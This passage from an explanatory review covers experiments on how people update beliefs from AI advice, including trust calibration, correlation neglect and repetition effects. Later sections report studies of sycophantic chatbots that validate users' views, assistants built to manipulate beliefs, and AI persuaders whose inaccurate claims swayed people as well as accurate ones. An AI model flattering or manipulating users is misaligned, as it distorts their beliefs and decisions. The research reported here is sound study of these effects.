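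The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that the patient didn't have the condition. Kovach and colleagues found signs in the same data that radiologists, like the people judging faces, revised their beliefs most when advice contradicted an extreme belief. This tendency probably helped people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but may have hurt experts whose confidence was often justified.

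To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted versions of Grether's rule to cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the AI. In the version that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading and wrongly treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates the probability at 20%. The AI's estimate is 50%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 for someone who has not seen the image. But the AI's estimate is based mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, raising her estimate to 27%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent of hers, she goes to 69%. If she still treats it as independent but gives it half its proper weight (an exponent of 0.5), she goes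 to 43%, still too high.

She has therefore both underweighted the AI and overreacted to it. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could never make advice harmful, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction changes her decision only when she should. But ignoring the overlap can push her past the correct belief and lead her to a worse decision. Urging her to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but worsen the overreaction.

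*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) builds a model around the same distinction, with one parameter for a worker's trust in the AI and another for her awareness of the correlation. Applying the model requires the worker's unassisted judgment, the AI's own judgment, the worker's assisted judgment and the correct answer, but an ordinary chat provides at most two of these.

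The face judgments probably had some overlap as well. Participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of faces, but given their average accuracies, they would have agreed on roughly 56% if their errors had been independent. Such overlap would be harder to see when asking about magnesium than when reading an X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues also had 33 radiologists read the same patients' cases again at intervals of at least two weeks. Seeing an AI prediction in an earlier session had no detectable effect on a later reading. The radiologists may have forgotten a single piece of advice about one of sixty patients, but users are less likely to forget advice about their own health.

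Longer use can change how readily people accept advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied hospital radiologists who used an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the cases that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The hospital did not randomly assign how much each radiologist used the AI, so the fall could reflect growing trust, a growing workload (each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled) or both.

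### Counting one source several times

In the radiology experiment, the AI's information overlapped with the radiologist's own, but when one source reaches a person several times, its answers overlap with each other. Enke and Zimmermann tested how people respond to such repetition when they know exactly how it arises.

Participants estimated a hidden number, described as the number of items in a container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally good signal. In one task, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. A control group saw these four numbers. The other group saw A's 12 and three messages, 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of A's signal and one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A reported 12 can work out that 10.5 is the average of 12 and 9. But a person who averages the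 four numbers in the second group gets 9.88, because all four include A's signal.

Participants could take part only after answering control questions about how the messages came about, and they had five minutes for each of ten tasks. Many still double-counted the information that the messages shared. On the researchers' measure of neglect, the median was 0.68 with correlated messages and 0.05 in the control group. Roughly doubling the stakes barely changed the median with correlated messages, which was then 0.65. Most people either corrected more or less fully for the overlap or hardly corrected at all, and those who hardly corrected mostly averaged the messages as they stood. The control group earned €12.92 on average, and the group with correlated messages earned €10.25.

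Participants neglected the correlation mainly because they didn't notice it. With only two messages, median neglect fell to zero. When the researchers added messages without making the arithmetic any harder, neglect returned. When participants worked with both the correlated and the independent messages, so that the difference stood out, the vast majority gave the rational answer.

These results don't settle whether someone with one assistant would show the same neglect. She might not, because every answer visibly comes from the same place, which resembles the version in which neglect disappeared. But she might, because her four answers about magnesium arrive over five weeks, in different words and mixed with other advice, and nobody shows her what four independent answers would have looked like. She also can't subtract what the answers have in common, because the assistant's lasting bias,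 unlike computer A's signal, never appears on its own.

### Repeated statements seem truer

Repetition can raise belief even when a person isn't trying to combine evidence. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had students rate 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether or not they actually were. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists later experiments that found the effect for rumours, opinions, product claims and health information.

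*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect varied considerably between studies.

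The leading explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, which makes it seem more coherent. Neither explanation requires people to remember where they came across the statement, so they could know that an assistant's repetition isn't evidence and still find the claim more plausible.

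Some of the conditions that Ye and colleagues compared have close parallels in the use of an assistant:

| Condition at first exposure or on repetition | Effect on truth ratings (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People judged whether the statement was true when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| They did an unrelated task with it | 0.42 |
| They only read or heard it | 0.47 |
| The statement came back in the same words | 0.36 |
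| It came back in different words | 0.63 |
| A cue at first exposure indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

The difference between repeating a claim in the same words and in different words wasn't statistically significant, so it's safest to assume that paraphrasing gives no protection against the effect of repetition. This matters because an assistant rarely repeats itself word for word.

People who judge whether a statement is true when they first see it seem to be less swayed by its repetition, at least for a while. Ruth does something like this when she asks whether magnesium works. When she asks about the dose and the answer assumes that the tablets work, she sees the same claim while thinking about something else, and the research suggests that repetition would sway her more. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but specific indications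 that a statement was false reversed the effect of repetition on average.

Differences in method are enough to explain why this research seems to conflict with the finding that confirming verdicts had no effect on beliefs above 62%. Participants in the face experiment had just committed to a probability and could leave it unchanged, while those in the repetition studies usually rated statements they had no opinion on. Judging a statement first also reduces the repetition effect to 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero. Truth ratings aren't probabilities, so the 0.37 can't be converted into a likelihood ratio.

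### One assistant repeating itself

None of these experiments tests Ruth's situation, in which one AI assistant gives the same person the same answer several times. No such test from 2025 or 2026 was found, although one may exist. Ye and colleagues' comparisons do not cover the number of repetitions or AI as a source.

Several recent projects come close to measuring how repeated AI advice changes a person's belief. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies repetition in simulated social media, but its users are language models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had repeated conversations without feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. It measures how an assistant's record affects how persuasive its next answer is, not the effect of hearing the same answer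 again. *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025) is a registered trial in which participants, paid for accuracy, give probabilities for five possible treatments before and after receiving ChatGPT's recommendation. They receive advice once for each of 15 medical cases, and the registry lists no results.

A direct test would require only small additions to these designs. Experimenters could give one group a single answer, a second group the same answer five times from one assistant, and a third group five answers from sources with independent errors, and record each person's belief after every answer. If each independent answer had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and people started at even odds, a correctly specified user would end at 60% in the second group and 88% in the third. If people in the second group levelled off between those values, how their beliefs changed after each answer would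 help show whether they were averaging, discounting the repetition or finding the claim more familiar.

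## Experiments: how people learn over many rounds whether to trust an assistant

How much an answer changes a user's belief depends on how reliable she thinks the assistant is, and she can revise that opinion every time she consults it. Experimenters study this by having people deal with the same source over many rounds. The experiments differ most in whether participants afterwards learn the right answer, a rough indication of it, or nothing. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula soon sees whether the formula works, but Ruth never finds out whether the assistant was right about magnesium.

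### Ten rounds with the right answer after each

Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants complete ten rounds of each of three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about photographs. In each round, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves. They then saw the right answer and the assistant's answer, even if they hadn't used it, and estimated the probability that the assistant's next answer would be right.

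The researchers compared these beliefs with the Beta–Binomial model, in which a prior consists of imagined past answers. To find out how many answers each participant was imagining, they asked what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. Suppose Anna starts at 60% and expects to go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 55% after a wrong one. In this model, the gap between the two equals 1/(imagined answers + 1). Anna's gap of about nine points is 1/11, so she reasons as if she had already seen ten answers, six of them right. The benchmark for each round is then:

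Bayesian step = (outcome − Bayesian estimate before the round) / (imagined answers + answers seen so far)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first answer is right, Anna should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.6)/(10 + 1), or 3.6 percentage points.

On average, participants moved 0.52 times as far as the benchmark. If Anna did so throughout the grammar task, and the assistant got three out of ten answers right, she would end up estimating its accuracy at about 52%. Bayes' rule would give 9/20, or 45%. The assistant's true accuracy was 30%, so about a third of her remaining error would come from conservatism and the rest from her prior, which ten rounds were too few to overcome.

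The estimate of 0.52 may overstate people's conservatism because it relies on their answers to two hypothetical questions, and random error in those answers would make their response to evidence look weaker than it was. The strictest version of the analysis used only 3,430 changes in belief, because many participants' hypothetical answers failed consistency checks. Looser versions used up to 6,560 and gave estimates of 0.47 to 0.49, so the exclusions had little effect on the result.

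For every 10 points higher a participant's belief in the assistant was at the end of one task, it was 3.0 points higher at the start of the next. The estimate was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis that makes less allowance for some people being more trusting in general. At these rates, if checking grammar corrections raised Ruth's estimate of her assistant's accuracy from 60% to 90%, she would start out 9 to 13 points more confident in its advice on supplements.

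Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a Bayesian should carry over some trust if assistants that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But in this experiment, carrying it over was misleading, which participants couldn't have known in advance. After the task with 90% accuracy, the assistant was right only 45% of the time on average in the next one, and after the task with 30% accuracy, it was right 75% of the time.

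Participants who thought the assistant more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them. They saw its answer whether or not they did so, so even those who had stopped relying on it could discover that it had improved. A real user who stops asking gets no such evidence. Schulz and colleagues mention a similar risk for readers who abandon a news source after a few apparent errors, and compare it to what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A user who underestimates an assistant may therefore take longer to correct the mistake than one who overestimates it, provided that the second user can check its answers.

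### Fifty rounds with a misleading confidence score

Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the score is often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct.

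The animation was no help, because the colours always had equal numbers of dots. The AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning what its score meant. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four versions:

| Version of the AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
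| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern could have reached 97%. To explain how participants learnt, Li and Steyvers describe each person by two numbers, her baseline trust b and her sensitivity to the score w:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its score

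A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. Participants started at about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. After each round, both numbers change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first proposed for Pavlovian conditioning:

- error = outcome − expected probability
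- new b = b + learning rate for b × error
- new w = w + learning rate for w × error × log odds of the score

Suppose a participant sees a score of 90%. With the starting values above, she expects the AI to be right with probability 89%. The AI is wrong, so the error is −0.89. With the learning rates estimated for wrong answers from the overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. She now expects the AI to be right with probability 82% when the score is 90%, and 55% when the score is 50%.

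In the Beta–Binomial model, each new answer changes the user's trust less than the one before, because she has already seen more evidence. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning rates stay constant, so a surprise in round 50 counts as much as the same surprise in round 1. This is useful when a company replaces the model behind an assistant, but it also means that a few recent errors can outweigh a long good record.

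The learning rates differed between right and wrong answers, in a way that depended on the version of the AI:

| | Rate for b after a right answer | After a wrong answer | Rate for w after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The rates were closer to equal with the standard and reversed versions, so the results don't support a general rule that people lose trust faster than they gain it. Schulz and colleagues found no significant asymmetry of this kind in how people learned about news sources.

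Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors, such as a mistake by a highly confident AI. But their overconfident AI hardly ever made such mistakes. Its wrong answers typically had a confidence score of about 50%, and under the study's settings fewer than one in fifty had a score of 80% or more. At 50% the log odds are zero, so a wrong answer there can change b but not w. Right answers typically had a score of about 88%, where w can change too. The asymmetry may therefore partly reflect where right and wrong answers fell on the scale, rather than a strategy participants used.

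The reversed score was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last twenty rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The unsuccessful participants in the reversed group ended with a w close to zero, which means they had learnt to ignore the score. The successful ones used the score backwards and ended with an average w of −2.15.

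All of this learning depended on frequent errors and immediate feedback. An assistant that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three errors in fifty answers, so a user would need far longer to learn what its errors have in common. If it answers in ordinary sentences, she also has to work out how much confidence "probably" or "it's likely" expresses.

### Why slant is harder to learn than reliability

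A source can be right most of the time and still favour one side. The experiments by Schulz and colleagues tested whether people notice this. Participants imagined living on a planet where, in each round, either a blue or a green policy was better. A news station showed them the votes of five experts, and they reported how sure they were that blue was better. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations:

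- The experts of a helpful station were each right 75% of the time.
- Those of a random station were right half the time.
- Those of an "opposite" station were right only 25% of the time, so the best response was to believe the reverse.
- Those of a slanted station voted for blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but voted for green only half the time when green was better.

After learning about a station, a Bayesian would respond to its votes as follows:

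| Experts voting for blue | Probability that blue is better, helpful station | Slanted station |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Over 99% | 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 96% | 68% |
| 3 of 5 | 75% | 19% |

A narrow majority for blue at the slanted station is evidence for green, because the station leans so far towards blue that the majority should have been larger if blue were better.

In the first experiment, 123 American adults learnt which policy was better after every round. They trusted the helpful station, largely discounted the random one, and learnt to reverse the opposite one's advice. By the end, they were almost as accurate with the opposite station as with the helpful one. A Bayesian model with some adjustments for individual habits described their learning well. But when three of the slanted station's experts voted for blue, participants' average belief was still close to 50%, and most responded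 as if the station had no slant.

One reason is that a single tally of right and wrong answers hides the slant. The slanted experts were right 70% of the time overall, barely less than the helpful ones. To notice the difference, a participant had to tally the rounds in which blue was better separately from those in which green was. Participants rated their trust in the slanted station second only to the helpful one, which is reasonable if one looks only at overall accuracy. Similarly, Ruth could find that her assistant is usually right about supplements without noticing that when it is wrong, it has almost always recommended one that doesn't work.

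In the second experiment, another 111 people never saw the truth. After each round they saw the votes of an independent panel, and they knew that each of its members was right 75% of the time. An ideal Bayesian would have learnt almost as much from this as from full feedback, but the participants didn't. On average, their responses to the slanted station showed no significant adjustment for its slant. The opposite station misled them into doing worse than chance for the first half of the rounds, and they did no better than chance after that.

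Participants also began by assuming that a new station was helpful, especially when the feedback was noisy. Schulz and colleagues say this may be a good habit where most sources are honest. But it means that people need evidence to become suspicious, and Ruth can probably learn less about magnesium from her nights of sleep than participants could learn about the better policy from the independent panel.

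### Judging an adviser without being told the answer

These participants slowly learnt from feedback how accurate a source was, but few learnt its slant, even when they saw the truth every time. Without feedback, a user can only judge an adviser by how well its advice fits her existing beliefs and its own earlier advice.

Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, studied the first of these clues with 307 participants in Toulouse. Each participant guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. They received advice from a robot that was equally likely to be perfect, meaning always right, or defective, meaning right only half the time. The advice was free for the first guess. Participants could then buy advice from the same robot for a second guess about a new ball, and they learnt the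 results only after both guesses.

This is a simple case of judging the claim and the source together. Because most of the balls are green, a perfect robot says "green" more often than a defective one. With seven green balls, hearing "green" should raise the probability that the robot is perfect from 50% to 58%, and hearing "blue" should lower it to 38%. The researchers asked 99 of the participants for this probability. On average, their answers after "green" and "blue" differed by 4.8 points, when the correct difference was 21. With six green balls, the correct difference was 10 points, but the participants' answers did not differ significantly.

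About half the participants (42% with seven green balls and 52% with six) didn't change their opinion of the robot in response to its advice. Another 12% to 13% changed it in the wrong direction. Participants still used the advice to revise their beliefs about the ball. They usually guessed the colour the robot named, and did so more often when it named the more common colour.

This is weaker evidence of a failure than it sounds, because the correct changes were small, the researchers didn't pay participants for accurate reports about the robot, and 50% is an easy answer to keep giving. Simulations by Hahn and colleagues suggest that keeping trust fixed may reduce accuracy only slightly. It could even protect a user, because an assistant would not gain her trust merely by agreeing with her.

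However, people have no opinion to defend about coloured balls. Bregolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it agreed with their views about investing. Users may therefore ignore agreement in a task with a robot and a jar, but treat it as a sign of quality when they care about the subject.

In another version, participants had two robots. Under the rules, if the robots disagreed, one had to be perfect and the other defective. With seven green balls, the robot that said "green" had a 70% chance of being the perfect one, so it was best to buy further advice only from that robot. Participants tended to buy from both or from neither, which means that many didn't act on the useful evidence each robot's advice gave about the other.

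Participants bought the robot's advice about 8 percentage points less often in the sessions where the researchers asked how likely the robot was to be perfect. Thinking about quality may have made them more cautious, but those sessions took place later and with different people, so the question may not be the cause.

### Suspicion of steady advice and of changing advice

The other clue is whether the advice stays the same. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studied this with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan. At the start of each game, the computer chose either a blue pot, in which three of the five balls were blue, or a red pot, in which three were red. In each round, an adviser privately drew three balls, putting each one back, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guessed the colour of the pot. The pot stayed the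 same for ten or twenty rounds, and nobody learnt its colour until the end.

An unbiased adviser earned points when the guesser guessed correctly, while a biased one earned points whenever the guesser chose a particular colour. In some games the adviser had a 50% or 80% chance of being unbiased, and in others the guesser knew the adviser was unbiased.

A guesser who draws no balls herself should always follow the advice. An unbiased adviser's hints are informative, and a biased adviser's are at worst worthless, because it is as likely to favour blue as red. If the adviser has a 50% chance of being unbiased, a first hint of "blue" means the pot is 57% likely to be blue. But when human advisers might be biased, guessers followed only about 75% of their hints.

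They were less likely to follow a hint that had just changed, but they were also less likely to follow a hint the longer it had stayed the same. The table converts the researchers' estimates into multipliers of the odds that a guesser follows a hint. A multiplier of 1 would mean no effect, and those marked with an asterisk are not statistically distinguishable from 1.

| Adviser | Hint has just changed | Each further repetition of a hint |
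|---|---|---|
| Human, may be biased | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Human, certainly unbiased | 0.39 | 1.20* |
| Computer, may be biased | 0.47 | 0.94* |
| Computer, certainly unbiased | 0.58* | 1.29* |

When guessers knew that a human adviser was unbiased, repeating a hint no longer made them less willing to follow it, but changing it still did. This fits the researchers' interpretation that people take steady advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. Both inferences have some basis, since a biased adviser has no reason to change the hint, and an unbiased one who changes it must have fairly balanced evidence. After the games, guessers who had seen more changes considered their adviser more likely to be unbiased. Their mistake was to reject the advice when they had no better information.

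In another version, guessers drew one ball of their own in each round. They relied heavily on whether the adviser agreed with their running count. Even this weak evidence of their own helped them reject wrong hints more often, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

### Is greater trust in a computer adviser warranted?

Overall, guessers followed computer advisers about 6 percentage points more often than human ones, but the standard error was 3.5 points, so there is some doubt about this difference. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people see computers as having no hidden agenda, and that algorithmic advice could help restore trust in experts.

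The guessers' behaviour was partly reasonable. Following the advice was the best policy in the basic game, and guessers with a computer adviser came closer to doing so. The unbiased computers also gave better advice, because they used all the balls drawn so far. Unbiased human advisers seem to have paid attention mainly to the latest draw, since 89.5% of their hints matched the majority colour of the latest three balls, compared with 63.1% for the computers.

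But the computers were just as likely to be biased as the human advisers, and the guessers knew the rules the computers followed. Guessers followed computers more than humans by the widest margin, about 15 percentage points, when the adviser was in fact biased and its hints contained no information about the pot. With unbiased advisers, compliance did not clearly differ between humans and computers. So recognising better advice doesn't seem to be why guessers followed computers more. In this game the extra compliance did them little harm, since following a worthless hint is no worse than guessing at random. It could do a user more harm if the worthless hint replaced evidence of her own.

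Kamijo and colleagues also say that resistance to both changed and repeated hints effectively disappears with a computer adviser. Their estimates support this only when the computer was certain to be unbiased, a condition with 18 participants. When the computer might be biased, a changed hint put guessers off almost as much as one from a human did. Their suspicion of repeated hints mostly disappeared, even though repetition was the only clue that could have pointed to bias. The comparison is also weaker because games with a possibly biased computer lasted twenty rounds, while those with a possibly biased human lasted ten.

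A real assistant may repeat a mistake without any hidden aim, and may change its answer by chance, so neither clue means quite what it did in the game. Unlike the guessers, Ruth also can't read the rules her assistant uses to decide what to recommend. The results from Waseda suggest that if its makers had trained it to say yes to magnesium every week, she would be less suspicious of it than of a shop assistant who told her the same thing.

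## Experiments: what biased, agreeable and persuasive assistants do to beliefs

The advisers in the Waseda game could only name a colour. A real assistant can also consistently err in one direction, take the user's side or argue for a position. Experimenters have built assistants that do each of these things and measured what people believed afterwards.

### A bias that users pick up

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to an AI and on to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more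 sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were often wrong, so the program could predict them better by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on nearly accurate answers with the same three-percentage-point bias, the bias didn't grow.

Another 50 people did the task alone and then for 300 rounds with the program. In each round they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the program disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. The researchers were more interested in the first answers, which participants gave before seeing the program's answer for that round. These were "more sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline, 50.7% in the first fifty rounds with the program and 61.4% in the last fifty.

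By the end, participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from their own rate to the program's, much as an averaging user would. If they had closed a constant share of the gap in each round, "more sad" would have made up about 57% of their answers over all 300 rounds. It made up 56.3%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The comparison is loose because participants changed their habit of judging new faces, while the averaging rule describes an opinion on one question.

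People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no clear drift, partly because those answers were less biased (about 55% were "more sad") and partly because they were labeled as human. When the researchers passed the program off as a person, participants' share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last fifty rounds.

In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After 30 rounds with an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. Another 50 people used only this algorithm for five blocks of rounds. Their estimates drifted by about 5 points, and the drift grew with each block. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and this effect also grew with use. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them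 more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally strong.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and they picked a White man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. The researchers did not test whether any of these biases lasted.

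### Slant in what an assistant writes

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people read AI-written summaries of historical events. The summaries subtly shifted their social and political opinions, even when the facts were accurate and the question had been neutral. The slant must lie in which facts the summaries include and how they present them, so a user would not find it by checking each fact.

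*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested assistants that deliberately manipulated people. Among its 1,035 participants, beliefs changed by about 16 points on average during a conversation. This is an average of absolute changes, so it also counts people who moved away from the assistant's position and people who gave a slightly different rating the second time. The effect of the manipulation itself could be considerably smaller. The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation.

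### More confidence without more truth

An agreeable assistant has no fixed position, because what it says depends on what the user has just said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models how this affects a Bayesian user who doesn't suspect it. The user has several hypotheses and names one at random, choosing each with a probability equal to her belief in it. The assistant then gives her an example that fits the hypothesis she named. She believes the example comes from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule.

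Suppose a user is looking for a rule about sets of three numbers. She is 80% sure that the numbers must go up by two and 20% sure of the true rule, which is that any even numbers will do. She names the first rule 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and each time she gets an example of the rule she named. Across many such users, each kind of example turns up as often as their beliefs predict. Their average belief in the first rule therefore stays at 80%, for the same reason that a correctly specified user can't expect her belief to drift. But each user becomes more certain of one rule or the other, and in the long run 80% of them become certain of the false one.

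Like the factual assistant in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, this assistant doesn't need to invent anything. A set such as 8, 10, 12 fits both rules. It misleads the user only because she thinks the assistant picked it independently of her guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 participants, who tried to discover a rule with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how confident they were in it, and before the second and third rounds the chatbot gave them a new set of numbers. The researchers varied how it chose them:

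| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants who saw random even numbers found the rule about five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The participants who saw random numbers also lost confidence, which was mostly justified because 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

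These results fit the accumulation of evidence better than averaging. A set such as 14, 90, 2 rules out "going up by two", so one example can eliminate a Bayesian's confidence in that rule, while a confirming example only adds to it. But participants gained less confidence than Bayesian theory predicts. Far more sets consist of even numbers than go up by two, so someone who thought 8, 10, 12 was a random example should have taken it as strong evidence for "going up by two".

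Some of the comparisons are also uncertain. The difference in rule discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. In the random group, 16% of participants dropped out before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group with confirming examples. The task was abstract, took about five minutes and gave people no reason to care which rule was right.

### Agreement about politics

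In the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics, including abortion and gun control. According to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views, some to one that challenged them and some to one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

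After a brief conversation with the validating chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

Averaging alone can't easily explain why views became more extreme, unless the chatbot's answers were more extreme than the users' views. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that people were adding up evidence without allowing for how the chatbot had selected it. This may also be why the confirming verdicts in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues had so little effect, since they came without reasons.

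### Agreement about personal conflicts

In personal conflicts, the belief at stake is often "I was right". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that, across 11 language models, assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It then reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

Cheng and colleagues described two experiments in detail in a 2025 preprint. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a similar conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an affirming or a non-affirming assistant for eight rounds. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

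| Difference between the affirming and the non-affirming assistant | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the conflict than the assistant did. Both experiments compared an affirming assistant with a non-affirming one, so part of the difference may have come from the non-affirming assistant persuading people that they were wrong. These results don't help decide between averaging and accumulating evidence, since both predict that a user moves towards an assistant that says she was right.

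Participants also trusted the affirming assistant more, rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Agreement seems to have mattered more here than in the jar-and-robot experiment by Bregolin and colleagues. If greater trust raises an averaging user's reliance weight, each agreeable conversation also increases the effect of the next one.

### Assistants that argue for a position

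The strongest evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

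| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders clearly outperformed the AI.

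The AI lost its advantage and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it take about 90 seconds to reply, as the debaters did. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a similar result from a 2025 study in which chatbots moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less.

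In the fourth experiment, the AI or a canvasser tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects are changes in agreement with policies and in willingness to give, so they don't show how much an assistant can change a factual belief. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and many people would not spend 14 minutes reading arguments for a policy otherwise.

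### Conspiracy beliefs that moved towards the evidence

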